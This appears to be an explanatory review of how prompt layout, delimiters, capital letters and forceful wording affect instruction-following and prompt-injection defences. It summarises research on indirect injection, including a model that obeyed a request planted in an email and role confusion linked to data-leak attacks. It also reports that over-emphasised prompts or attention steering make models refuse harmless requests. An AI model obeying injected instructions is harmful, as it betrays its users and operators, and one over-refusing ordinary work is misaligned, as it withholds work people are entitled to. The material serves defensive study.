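# How Prompt Formatting and Emphasis Affect Instruction-Following and Prompt-Injection Defences

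## Instructions, data and the marks between them

A large language model generates text in response to a prompt, and both the prompt's content and its layout affect the answer. Layout covers the tags, quotation marks and headings that divide a prompt into parts, the order of those parts, and the capital letters or urgent phrases that make one part stand out. These features matter most when a prompt includes text that the model should read without obeying, such as a web page, a job application or an email. Such text can contain instructions, and models sometimes follow them, a problem security researchers call prompt injection. In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, placed it first among risks to language-model applications for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes, however,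 that recorded incidents are still fairly few.

### One sequence of tokens

A model receives its whole input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in numerical form. The application builds this sequence by joining text from several sources end to end. The operator, the company or developer that runs the application, provides standing instructions, usually called the system prompt. The user provides a request, and search results, files and emails come from outside sources.

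Chat models rely on roles to separate text from different sources. A role labels a message's source, typically as system, user, assistant (the model's own replies) or tool (results from outside programs). A chat template is the rule for writing those labels into the sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running models, explains that the developer's program holds the chat as a list of messages, each with a role and content. The template turns this list into a single string, often with special tokens between messages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines special tokens as vocabulary entries that carry structure instead of linguistic content.

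The format that OpenAI documents for its gpt-oss models is typical. A message begins with a start token (number 200006 in the vocabulary), followed by the name of the role, a token that separates the header from the content, the text itself and an end token (number 200007). If the model looks up the weather, the tool's answer goes into the same sequence as another message in this format, and only the header distinguishes it from a user's question.

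Templates differ from model to model. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are built on the same base model but use different tokens, and Hugging Face warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. Many templates also end with tokens that open the assistant's turn. If a developer leaves them out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A model has to learn from training what each token implies about the text that should come next.

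Some models, such as Gemma-2, have no system role, so the experiments in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) used a system prompt for Llama and Qwen models but not for Gemma. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues had the same problem in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (2024) and put plain-text labels before each part of the prompt. Comparing models therefore also means comparing their templates. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) points out one use for this variety, which is that an effect that persists across many different role tokens cannot be an artefact of one template.

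### Prompt injection and the instruction hierarchy

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that gets a model to follow an instruction its operator or user did not give. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attributes it to applications concatenating untrusted input with a prompt that a more trusted party wrote. In direct prompt injection, the untrusted source is the person typing to the model, who tries to override the operator. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the text in something the model will later read, and the user is often the victim. Indirect injection works through an embedded instruction, meaning any instruction, harmful or not, inside text the model is only meant to process.

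Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023) expressed this as a formula in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*. The application returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*), where *f* is the model, *s* is the instruction for the intended task, *x* is the data and ⊕ joins two strings. An attacker cannot change *s* but can replace *x* with an altered version, *x̃*, that contains another instruction and perhaps some data for it. The application then returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*), and the attack succeeds if that output accomplishes the attacker's task.

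The operation ⊕ alone does not mark where *s* ends, so applications usually add something at the join. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes the prompt as a combination of the outside content, the user's instruction and a template that the application fixes in advance. An operator can use the template to add warnings about the outside content. The template can also include delimiters, which are characters, tags or tokens that mark where one part of a prompt ends and another begins.

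Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection because the database engine never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting the same fix for language models, which have no separate channel for commands and only predict the next token. On this view, marking the data can make an attack harder, but there is a good chance that no defence will ever prevent these attacks completely.

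An instruction hierarchy is a ranking of roles that determines which instruction a model should follow when two conflict. For gpt-oss, OpenAI gives the order as system, developer, user, assistant, tool, where the developer message holds what most people would call the system prompt. A forum user in *How to Effectively Use the "developer" Role in OpenAI Responses API?* quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, which gave no authority to tool messages or to untrusted text quoted inside other messages. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), who credit the idea to Wallace and colleagues (2024), write that a model should take information from tool output but not commands. The model may therefore use facts from an email, but it is not bound by the email's requests. Developers train models to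 follow this ranking, but nothing in the sequence of tokens enforces it.

A model can respect the ranking only if it keeps track of each passage's role, and there is evidence that it does so poorly. Ye and colleagues trained a classifier to identify roles from the internal activations of gpt-oss-20b, using identical text inside different role tags so that it could learn only from the tags. In a short conversation about gardening, the classifier gave the model's reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's. The passages' style had outweighed the tags. Activations are only indirect evidence of behaviour, but role confusion in them correlated with successful attacks in a test of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier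 found the least confusion and 70% where it found the most.

Style, delimiters, emphasis and position are all cues, which here means surface features of a prompt that a model can react to without understanding the content.

### An email with a request in it

Suppose a mail assistant is instructed only to summarise the user's email in two sentences. The email is from a colleague, Maria, who writes that Thursday's meeting has moved to three o'clock and asks for a team lunch suggestion. A correct summary gives the new time and mentions Maria's request. If the assistant suggests a Thai restaurant instead, it has followed an instruction embedded in the email.

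This example contains no attack, so it is a cleaner test. According to Ye and colleagues, a model can resist an injection either because it identifies the text as outside data or because it recognises a familiar attack from training, such as a request for a file of passwords. Maria's request doesn't resemble an attack, so training on past attacks cannot help. Naming a restaurant is also harmless, so training to refuse harmful requests cannot help either.

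Zverev and colleagues report a real failure of nearly this kind. They set up Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, as an email client, told it not to answer any requests or commands in the emails, and asked it for a summary. The email, enclosed in tags, announced a team-building event and asked for a confirmation, adding that the matter was urgent. The model issued the command to send the confirmation. Because the prompt combined a prohibition, tags and a claim of urgency, we cannot tell from this failure how much any of them mattered.

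To find out, a tester would start with the plain version of Maria's email and change one thing at a time. Cues can appear in the operator's instruction, at the boundary around the email, or in the request itself.

| Place | Single change to the plain version | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instruction | Put the same instruction in capital letters | Whether letter case alone keeps the model to the summary |
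| Operator's instruction | Add a sentence telling the model not to act on requests in the email | Whether an explicit warning helps |
| Boundary | Put a tag before and after the email | Whether a visible edge helps with no warning to explain it |
| Boundary | Deliver the email in a tool message instead of the user's message | Whether the role makes a difference |
| Boundary | Move the instruction from before the email to after it | Whether position makes a difference |
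| Maria's request | Put the same request in capital letters | Whether letter case alone draws the model off its task |
| Maria's request | Add that the matter is urgent | Whether a claim of urgency does so |

The operator controls the instruction and the boundary, and a defence that changes only these is a prompt-based defence. Whoever writes the email controls the request. Both can use the same cues, so capital letters might strengthen either the instruction to summarise or the request for a restaurant.

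Some published tests change more than one thing at once. The template that Zverev and colleagues show for GPT-4 puts the task and the data in separate tags and also adds several sentences telling the model to follow only the task. If the model then ignores more embedded instructions, either change may be the cause. *The Self-Correction Illusion* uses a stricter design that keeps the text identical to the byte and changes only the role around it.

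The effect of position is similarly hard to isolate. When Yi and colleagues planted instructions in the data for several tasks, GPT-4 followed them in 39% of summarisation cases but only 15% of email question-answering cases. They suggest that the order of the prompt may explain the gap, because the user's question came last in the email task and nothing followed the text in the summarisation task. That is plausible, but the two tasks also used different documents. Their comparison of instructions planted at the beginning, middle and end of a document is better evidence. The end worked best on the four models they examined, all of which are now old.

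### Typographic and verbal emphasis

Two of the changes to Maria's request add emphasis. The capital letters are typographic emphasis, which changes the appearance of the words but not the words themselves. The word "urgent" is verbal emphasis, which adds or changes words to claim urgency, importance or priority.

Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, define the typographic kind exactly. They allow any change of letter case, provided the original and altered texts are identical when both are converted to lower case. Words, order, punctuation and spacing therefore stay fixed. A human reader would call the two versions the same sentence, but the model may receive different input, because its tokeniser, the component that cuts text into tokens, may turn a capitalised word into different tokens from the lower-case one.

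Verbal emphasis can change what a text asks for as well as its tone. For their tests, Zverev and colleagues wrote 50 simple questions to plant in the data, then a second, more insistent set that pressed the model to deal with the question before its original task. If a model answers more of the insistent questions, it may be reacting to the tone or following the added instruction about which task to do first. Maria's email raises a similar doubt, because urgency is a fact about her request and a good summary might well report it.

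Many prompts combine the two kinds. An operator who puts the word "IMPORTANT" in front of an instruction adds both a claim of priority and capital letters. To separate their effects, a tester needs four versions of the prompt: the plain instruction, the instruction in capitals, the instruction with "important" in lower case, and both together. Without the middle two, the tester can find that the emphatic version works better but cannot tell whether the capitals caused the improvement.

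### Scoring the outcome

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model carries out the embedded instruction. Maria's email involves no attacker, but the same measure applies, counting how many of a hundred such emails lead the model to suggest lunch.

The count needs a baseline because a model can satisfy the attacker's goal with no injected prompt present. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in long documents, also measures how often this happens, and found a rate of 3% on its paper-review task. A mail assistant would almost never recommend a restaurant unprompted, so a suggestion in the output is strong evidence that it followed the request. If Maria had instead asked her reader to keep it brief, any short summary would have looked like a success, even if the assistant had ignored her request.

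A weak model can also look safe because it cannot do what the embedded instruction asks. Liu and colleagues score attacks in two ways. The first score compares the output with the correct answer to the attacker's task. The second compares it with the answer the same model gives when set that task directly, so the model's ordinary mistakes no longer make it look safer. Their strongest attack averaged 0.62 on the first score and 0.78 on the second, across ten models from 2023 or earlier and 49 pairs of tasks. Zverev and colleagues make a similar correction in their separation score, which counts only embedded instructions that the model can carry out when asked.

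A low attack success rate is of little use if the assistant no longer does its job, so researchers who test defences also report utility, which is how well the model performs its intended task. Liu and colleagues measure it on data that contains no attack, before and after adding the defence. For the mail assistant, utility is the quality of the summaries. A defence that deleted every request from incoming mail would stop the lunch suggestions, but the user would never learn that Maria had asked for one. Zverev and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the share of test questions that a model answers when they appear in its instructions, so a model could have high utility by their measure and still write poor summaries.

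A false refusal occurs when a defence rejects a harmless input. The defence may be the model itself or a guard model, a separate classifier that labels input as safe or as an attack before the main model acts on it. Liu and colleagues measure the equivalent for detectors as a false positive rate, the fraction of clean data samples that a detector wrongly flags. This rate depends on which clean samples are used. A guard model that flagged every sentence phrased as a request would seem accurate on encyclopaedia articles, which seldom contain requests, but it would reject Maria's email and many other ordinary emails.

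## How small formatting changes alter a model's answers

Formatting cues change a model's answers even when nobody is attacking it. The clearest evidence comes from ordinary benchmark questions, which have known answers and contain no embedded instructions. A tester can change the layout of a prompt without changing its meaning and measure whether accuracy changes.

### A grammar of equivalent formats

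Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied prompt formats systematically by writing a grammar of plausible formats. A prompt in their grammar consists of fields, each with a label such as "Passage", punctuation such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Other rules set the separators between fields, the numbering of options and the letter case of labels. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same labels in the same structure, so replacing every colon with a dash gives an equivalent format.

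They measure sensitivity by the performance spread, the gap between the scores of the best and worst formats. For formats *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, a dataset *D* and a score *m*, the spread is max *m*(*p*ᵢ, *D*) − min *m*(*p*ᵢ, *D*). They measured it on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks using three sizes of LLaMA-2, two versions of Falcon-7B, and GPT-3.5, all now outdated. Later papers usually quote a spread of 76 accuracy points, which is the maximum for LLaMA-2-13B. The median spread over ten random formats was 7.5 points.

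The gap between a model's best and worst scores across formats, or spread, can grow but not shrink as the tester adds formats. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would widen it by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. When they searched 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6. GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. Spreads from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies tested a similar number of formats.

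Very small edits could have large effects. In a task about classifying stereotypes, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83% when Sclar and colleagues took the valid answer with the highest probability as the model's answer. When they instead scored the text that the model generated, removing the colons lowered accuracy from 61% to 33%. The better format therefore depended on the scoring method as well as on the model.

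Good formats did not carry over well between models. When one format beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model in only 56% to 61% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

### Thirty separators between worked examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of changing the character that separates examples in a benchmark prompt. These prompts often show the model a few example questions with their answers before the real question. Su and colleagues tried 30 delimiters between the examples, including the newline, the comma and the hash sign, and kept the questions and examples the same. The benchmarks were MMLU (many academic subjects), ARC-challenge (science questions) and commonsense-QA.

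| Model | Spread on MMLU | Spread on ARC-challenge | Spread on commonsense-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |

Su and colleagues conclude that scale does not improve robustness, but the results for the two Llama models are mixed. The model with 70 billion parameters has a smaller spread than the one with 8 billion on two benchmarks and a much larger spread on the third.

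A wide spread in scores can come from one unusual separator or from scatter across all thirty. On commonsense-QA, Gemma scored 65.0 with the question mark and between 79.0 and 81.4 with every other separator, so one character accounts for nearly all of its 16.4-point spread. Llama-3.1-70B's scores on the same benchmark were scattered across the separators, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points.

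The same check matters for GPT-4o, the only closed model in the study. Its MMLU scores range from 33.0 with the question mark to 78.6 with the @ sign. This 45.6-point spread is the largest in the study on that benchmark, but the standard deviation is only 8.8. Only the question mark and the colon (48.9) scored below 61. Leaving them out cuts the spread to 17.6 points and the standard deviation to about 4.1, almost the same as for Llama-3.1-70B on MMLU. Those two characters account for about three-quarters of the variance.

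Both separators are ordinary punctuation that a developer might choose, and the question mark was also Gemma's worst separator on all three benchmarks, so the low scores are not necessarily flukes. But the scoring method may have contributed to them. Su and colleagues could not get answer probabilities for GPT-4o, so they extracted its choice from generated text, using their own filter after the standard one failed. A score of 33 could reflect wrong answers or right answers in a form the filter missed.

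Su and colleagues recommend the newline and the exclamation mark as separators, which did well on the open models. On GPT-4o, both score below the average of 69.3, and the exclamation mark is the third-worst separator. Sclar and colleagues likewise found that formats can fail to transfer between models.

The full MMLU scores show that changing the separator can change which model ranks first, but they don't fully support the paper's claim that a tester can put any model first this way. When all three small models get the same separator, Qwen leads with most separators and Gemma leads with a few, such as the hash sign and the newline. Llama-3.1-8B leads only when its rivals get a worse separator than it does. Even so, a leaderboard's choice of a single separator partly determines which model wins, and the same could be true of a ranking of defences.

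### Telling the model what the separator is

One remedy is to add a line to the prompt that names the separator. On MMLU, this raised Qwen's average across all thirty separators by 14.2 points, from 49.7 to 63.9, and the two Llama models' averages by about 3 points each. On commonsense-QA, the Llama models gained more than 25 points. The added line also states that multiple-choice questions with answers will follow, so naming the separator may not account for all of the improvement.

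A higher average score does not always mean lower sensitivity to formatting. Qwen's spread on MMLU fell from 23.5 points to 15.7, and Llama-3.1-70B's spread on commonsense-QA fell from 40.0 to 17.9. But Llama-3.1-8B's spread on commonsense-QA rose from 29.1 to 46.4, because its scores improved greatly with most separators and barely changed with the underscore.

Training may do more to reduce this sensitivity. Su and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a public instruction dataset, once normally and once with random separators in the chat template. They report that the random version failed because it did not raise scores consistently. But after normal fine-tuning, the model's scores on each benchmark already varied by only 1 to 2 points across the thirty separators, so there was little sensitivity left to remove. Even a small model can therefore be nearly insensitive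 to the choice of separator.

### What the attention measurement tells us

Su and colleagues also looked for a mechanism, using a task in which the prompt lists pairs of keys and values and the model must return the value for one key. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. They scored how strongly the model relied on the target key relative to the other keys. This score was 25% higher with a newline than with a space, a difference far too large to be chance. They think a good separator directs attention to the relevant part of the prompt.

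The scores come from feature ablation, which ordinarily means altering part of the input and recording how much the output changes. This measures what the output depends on, but doesn't directly measure the model's attention weights. A model that answers correctly must also depend on the target key, so a higher score may only reflect more correct answers. Showing that attention causes the improvement would require changing the attention while keeping the separator fixed, then checking whether accuracy changes too. The comparison also covers only one model and two separators.

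### How much of it is bad scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. On ARC-challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates when they scored it by the likelihood of each answer option. When they had another model judge whether the written answer was correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. Rankings of the four open models also became much more stable, and their average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

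This is relevant to the separator results because Su and colleagues used answer probabilities for their open models, two of which Hua and colleagues also tested. It doesn't overturn those results, since Hua and colleagues did not vary the separator. To check whether they hold, someone would need to rerun the test of thirty separator characters with a judge that reads the answers.

In *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), the same model scores near chance with a strict JSON wrapper and above 0.75 with one built from delimiters, often because the benchmark's software could not parse the JSON run's output. Such parsing failures are scoring artefacts if the aim is to measure knowledge, but they are real failures in the many applications where a program has to read the output.

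### Newer models

The choice between common layouts now seems to have little effect on most leading models. In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, McMillan (2026) gave 11 models a database description in four formats and had them write queries. Average accuracy ranged from 72.3% to 75.4% across formats, a difference that was not statistically significant. Five of the six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had spreads between 1.6 and 5.4 points. The sixth, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a spread of 12.2 points, and the five open models had spreads between 9.8 and 20.1. Testing four formats tends to produce a smaller spread than testing thirty or 320, so these results don't prove that the effect has declined since 2023, but they do allow a fair comparison between leading and open models.

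Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, varied both the layout and the amount of material in the prompt. In his first experiment, five models wrote a short essay under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, presented as markdown, plain text, prose or a table. The share of rules obeyed differed by no more than about two points between markdown and plain text in 25 of 30 comparisons. Format generally made little difference, except for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Compared with plain text, it scored 18.1 points lower with 40 rules in prose and 15.0 points lower with 80 rules in a table. Its failed responses often contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like internal rule-checking.

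Two other factors mattered at least as much as layout. Moving the 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message changed compliance by up to 8.7 points, but it helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 5. The number of rules had by far the largest effect. With 10 rules, between 59% and 94% of responses obeyed all of them, and with 80, almost none did in any format.

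Eliav's second experiment had the models look up facts in an invented encyclopaedia of up to 512,000 tokens. Up to about 64,000 tokens, every model was close to perfect in every format. Beyond that, large differences appeared:

| Model and nominal length | Markdown | Plain text | Prose | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 128,000 tokens | 82% | 38% | 87% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, 512,000 tokens | 67% | 87% | 67% | 82% |

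Plain text was the best format for Sonnet and the worst for Haiku. It takes fewer tokens than the other formats to present the same facts, which may have helped Sonnet but makes Haiku's poor result harder to explain. Each percentage rests on 20 questions asked three times, so the smaller gaps may be noise, but a 48-point gap is too large for that. Part of the difference for Sonnet was in how often it attempted an answer. With markdown, three-quarters of its errors were statements that it lacked the information.

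Wording has kept more of its influence than layout has. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, for answers of an exact length and changed only how they phrased the requirement. Across nine models, "Answer using exactly N words" produced the right length 54.9% of the time. The rate was 48.2% for a longer positive sentence, 36.7% for a positive sentence with the number at the end, and 33.8% for an instruction to avoid any other number of words. The last two rates are close, so negative phrasing alone cannot explain the drop.

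In a wider comparison of eleven models, "Use no word count except N" reduced compliance from 49.2% to 18.7% and reversed the order of 24.1% of model pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from first place to fifth. Some of these phrasings are awkward and could be misunderstood, but compliance also fell with another phrasing that all five human annotators agreed demanded exactly N words. Models followed it 12.2 points less often than the plain version. The effect also depends on the task. When models had to return strictly valid JSON, the "avoid" wording did best, at 20.6% against 13.1%.

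Sensitivity to formatting has probably shrunk for familiar layouts on tasks well within a leading model's ability. It persists near the limits of a model's context, in particular combinations of model and format, and in strict requirements that models often fail anyway. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) is consistent with this. Across 12,000 instructions with 11 variants each, higher average scores went with smaller variation, and the average statistically explained 70% of the differences in variation. Some of that is arithmetic, because scores near the maximum have little room to vary. None of these 2026 studies repeats the older punctuation tests on new models, so there is no direct before-and-after comparison.

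Individual answers can also change while average accuracy stays stable. Human annotators for Hua and colleagues checked 50 ARC-challenge questions and found that Gemma-2's answer switched between right and wrong across templates on 14% of them, although its overall accuracy hardly changed. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) attributes 54% of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between the phrasing and the example, meaning that a phrasing that helps with one question can hurt with another. If the same is true of embedded instructions, a mail assistant could have the same attack success rate with two delimiters but obey instructions in different emails under each.

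## Capital letters and forceful wording

People use capital letters and forceful wording to make one part of a prompt count for more than the rest. This works only if the model reacts to the emphasis internally and the reaction changes its answer in the intended direction. A strong internal reaction doesn't guarantee a better answer. The outcome also depends on whether the prompt contains a competing instruction, especially one from someone with more authority.

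### Capital letters and attention

A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. The earlier tokens get weights that sum to one, so one word can gain attention only if others lose it. Dillitzer and colleagues measured how letter case affects these weights in 13 models, four of which also accept images. For the text-only models, they used two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and ARC-challenge, and SQuAD, a reading test in which the model finds the answer in a passage. In each prompt they found the correct answer, then applied 15 patterns of capitals and lower case to the answer, the rest of the text, or both.

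The table shows five of these patterns on MMLU-Pro. Each cell gives the model's accuracy, followed by the correct answer's share of attention just before the model starts its reply.

| Letter case | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 29.6% / 1.7% | 29.8% / 2.0% | 52.7% / 3.6% |
| Everything in capitals | 28.1% / 1.8% | 29.7% / 2.3% | 51.7% / 3.8% |
| Answer in capitals, rest in lower case | 44.4% / 2.2% | 45.1% / 3.7% | 61.8% / 4.6% |
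| Answer in lower case, rest in capitals | 29.0% / 1.7% | 28.4% / 2.3% | 51.6% / 3.7% |
| Answer in alternating case, rest in lower case | 21.1% / 2.7% | 22.0% / 3.5% | 52.9% / 5.3% |

In this test, capitalising only the answer raised its share of attention by more than a quarter and accuracy by 9 to 15 points. Capitalising everything changed little. A lower-case answer surrounded by capitals brought no such gain, although it stands out just as clearly to a human reader.

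Dillitzer and colleagues found the same need for contrast in a test with no correct answer to highlight. They wrote 500 neutral sentences, picked one word in each, and asked Qwen2.5-7B which word it had focused on most. Its answer was the chosen word 12.6% of the time in normal sentences, 10.8% when the whole sentence was in capitals, and 93.0% when only the chosen word was in capitals. When the other words were in alternating case, the figure for a capitalised word fell to 35.0%. A model's report of its own focus may not be accurate, but these answers show that the capitals affected its output as well as its attention weights.

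SQuAD, the reading test, is an exception. Mistral-7B's attention to the answer rose from 1.2% to 3.2% when only the answer was in capitals, and to 3.1% when the whole prompt was. The other six text models without a reasoning phase followed the same pattern. Capitals raised attention on SQuAD even without contrast, so the paper's argument about contrast fits the multiple-choice tests better.

Some of the extra attention may also come from how Dillitzer and colleagues measured it. They added up the weights of all the tokens in the answer, and a tokeniser often splits an unusually capitalised word into more tokens. More tokens can produce a larger sum even if no single token gets extra weight. Dillitzer and colleagues reply that the effect appears with several kinds of tokeniser, but most tokenisers split unusual capitalisation, so this does not rule out the explanation.

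### Why more attention did not reliably help

Capitalising the correct option gives the answer away, which explains the large accuracy gains. The gains were much smaller on SQuAD, at no more than about two points for any of the seven models. None of the 15 patterns put a single wrong option in capitals, so we don't know how readily the models would have followed a misleading hint. The results show that models use capitals as a hint, but not that they are more likely to obey an instruction in capitals.

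Alternating case, in which every other letter is a capital, received more attention than ordinary capitals in six of the seven models on MMLU-Pro, but it lowered accuracy on ARC-challenge in all seven. Accuracy fell most in Llama-3.1-8B, from 72.7% to 41.9%. This is probably because the model attends to the word but represents it poorly. Dillitzer and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of both styles with those of normal text, on a scale where 1 means identical direction. The average similarity was 0.50 for capitals and 0.34 for alternating case.

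Accuracy can also improve with almost no shift in attention. On a coding test, Qwen2.5-7B solved 11.9% of problems with normal text and 17.0% when the whole prompt was in lower case, which left attention to the target words almost unchanged. It also solved 17.0% with the target words in capitals, so that gain may not come from emphasis.

Dillitzer and colleagues report that two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, hardly reacted to letter case. They suggest that the thinking acts as a buffer that filters out typography. This is plausible, but their measurements are weak evidence for it:

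- They recorded attention before the models had generated any text, so thinking could not have reduced the effect.
- The reaction was small in absolute terms but not in relative ones. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, capitals raised the answer's share on ARC-challenge from 0.6% to 0.9%, an increase of about half. The increase for Qwen2.5-7B, which has no reasoning phase, was about a third.
- Accuracy had almost no room to fall. With normal text, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 6.8% on ARC-challenge and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.9%, when guessing would give about 25%. The scoring method probably missed their answers.

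Reasoning also gave no protection in the models that accept images. Unusual letter case in the text drew these models' attention away from the picture, and the effect was stronger in the two reasoning models than in the other two.

### Emphasis on an instruction with no rival

When nothing in the prompt contradicts an instruction, emphasis has limited room to help. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2024 on ordinary writing tasks with a single formatting rule, such as a maximum length. The models obeyed the rule between 75% and 91% of the time. Emphasis could at most prevent the remaining failures, and some of those happen because the rule is hard to follow, not because the model neglects it. For example, a model that miscounts its words will not necessarily count better if the limit is in capitals.

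Forceful wording can also make a model apply an instruction too broadly. Anthropic warned developers about this for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which respond more strongly to the system prompt than earlier models did. Developers had written forceful prompts because older models often failed to use a tool when they should. With the newer models, the same prompts could make the model use the tool too often. Anthropic advised developers to "dial back any aggressive language", for example by replacing a capitalised command to use a tool with a plain sentence about when to use it.

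Suppose the operator of the mail assistant writes, in capitals, that it must check the calendar whenever an email mentions a meeting. An older model might need the emphasis, but a more responsive one might open the calendar even for a newsletter about a meeting that took place last year. The same instruction, written plainly, leaves the model more room to judge whether the rule applies.

Developers can also make an instruction distinct without capital letters or forceful wording. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises them to put instructions, context and input in separate tags, which it says reduces misinterpretation. It also says that even one sentence giving the model a role can make a difference.

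This advice comes from a company that can observe how its models behave, but not from a controlled comparison of capitals with lower case. The nearest measurements are the word-count tests by Zhan and colleagues, in which the plainest request worked better than a more absolute-sounding one, so clarity seems to have mattered more than force, at least for that task.

### Steering attention without changing the text

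Capitalising a word changes its tokens as well as the attention it receives, so capitals are a poor way to isolate the effect of attention. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) avoids this problem with a method called SpotLight, which leaves the text unchanged and increases the model's attention to a passage the user marks.

SpotLight intervenes only when the passage receives too little attention. Let *ψ* be the share of attention that the passage receives from a token, and let *τ* be the target share, which Venkateswaran and Contractor set at 0.1. If *ψ* is below *τ*, SpotLight adds log(*τ*/*ψ*) to the passage's raw attention scores. This multiplies the passage's weights by *τ*/*ψ* before the model scales all the weights to sum to one, so the passage's new share is *τ*/(1 − *ψ* + *τ*).

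For a passage with a share of 0.02, the multiplier is 5 and the new share is 0.1/1.08, or about 0.093. A passage that already has the target share gets no boost. The software repeats this calculation in every layer and every attention head. Attention heads are parallel units that each compute their own weights.

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models from 2023 and 2024, using IFEval, a benchmark of requests with one to three checkable rules, such as a minimum length. With all seven models, SpotLight raised the share of responses that obeyed every rule, by about eight percentage points on average. The share rose from 42% to 51% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 49% to 55% for Qwen2.5-72B. They report a relative improvement of 26%, but the scores in their table give about 18%.

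These results are better evidence than the letter-case study that attention can affect how well a model follows instructions, because only the attention changed. Su and colleagues' work on separators did not include such a direct test. However, Venkateswaran and Contractor had another model rewrite the IFEval prompts to put the rules in a separate passage, so the gains may be smaller for ordinary requests that mix rules with the task.

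Attention to an instruction tends to fade over a long conversation. Over five turns, the models' average accuracy fell by 18.2% without SpotLight's steering and 9.3% with it. Repeating the instructions at every turn limited the fall to about 5%, compared with about 20% when they appeared only at the start. Any developer can use this form of emphasis, while SpotLight needs access to the model's internal calculations. Combining repetition with SpotLight improved results further.

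Too much steering produced the same kind of over-obedience that Anthropic described. In one test, the system prompt told the models to refuse requests on certain harmful topics. As Venkateswaran and Contractor raised the target share, the models refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. An older method that adds a fixed amount of attention made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B refuse every harmless request in the test. At an extreme setting, SpotLight made a model's output incoherent.

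### Strict wording when instructions conflict

Emphasis can have more effect when two instructions conflict. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 3,538 examples for this situation. Its ranking of roles broadly matches OpenAI's, with system messages first and tool results last. In a typical example, the system message is an instruction to extract the verbs from the user's text, and that text includes a request for a Spanish translation. The correct response is to list the verbs, because the system message ranks higher.

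The 13 models tested, all now old, did badly when instructions conflicted. GPT-4o's average score fell from 91.9 without a conflict to 70.0 with one, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 92.3 to 14.0. The best open model with a conflict was Qwen-2-72B, at 47.8.

Zhang and colleagues wrote plain and strict versions of many instructions. The strict versions tell the model to follow only that instruction, for instance by outputting nothing except the translation, but they don't use capitals. The table gives average scores for the higher-ranked task, so a higher number means the model respected the ranking more often.

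| Task | Both plain | Only higher-ranked strict | Only lower-ranked strict | Both strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 31.8 | 37.1 | 9.3 | 16.3 |
| Generation | 28.3 | 50.6 | 10.4 | 24.5 |
| Classification | 25.9 | 47.0 | 21.5 | 38.8 |
| Tool results that contain instructions | 22.2 | 33.3 | 12.1 | 13.1 |

Strict wording helped whichever instruction used it. With a strict system message, the score for defending a secret password against extraction by users also rose from 33.3 to 45.2. When both instructions were strict, the higher-ranked task scored lower than it did with two plain instructions in three of the four rows and higher only in classification, so the effects did not cancel out. An operator who answers forceful text with forceful text may therefore still do worse than if both had stayed plain.

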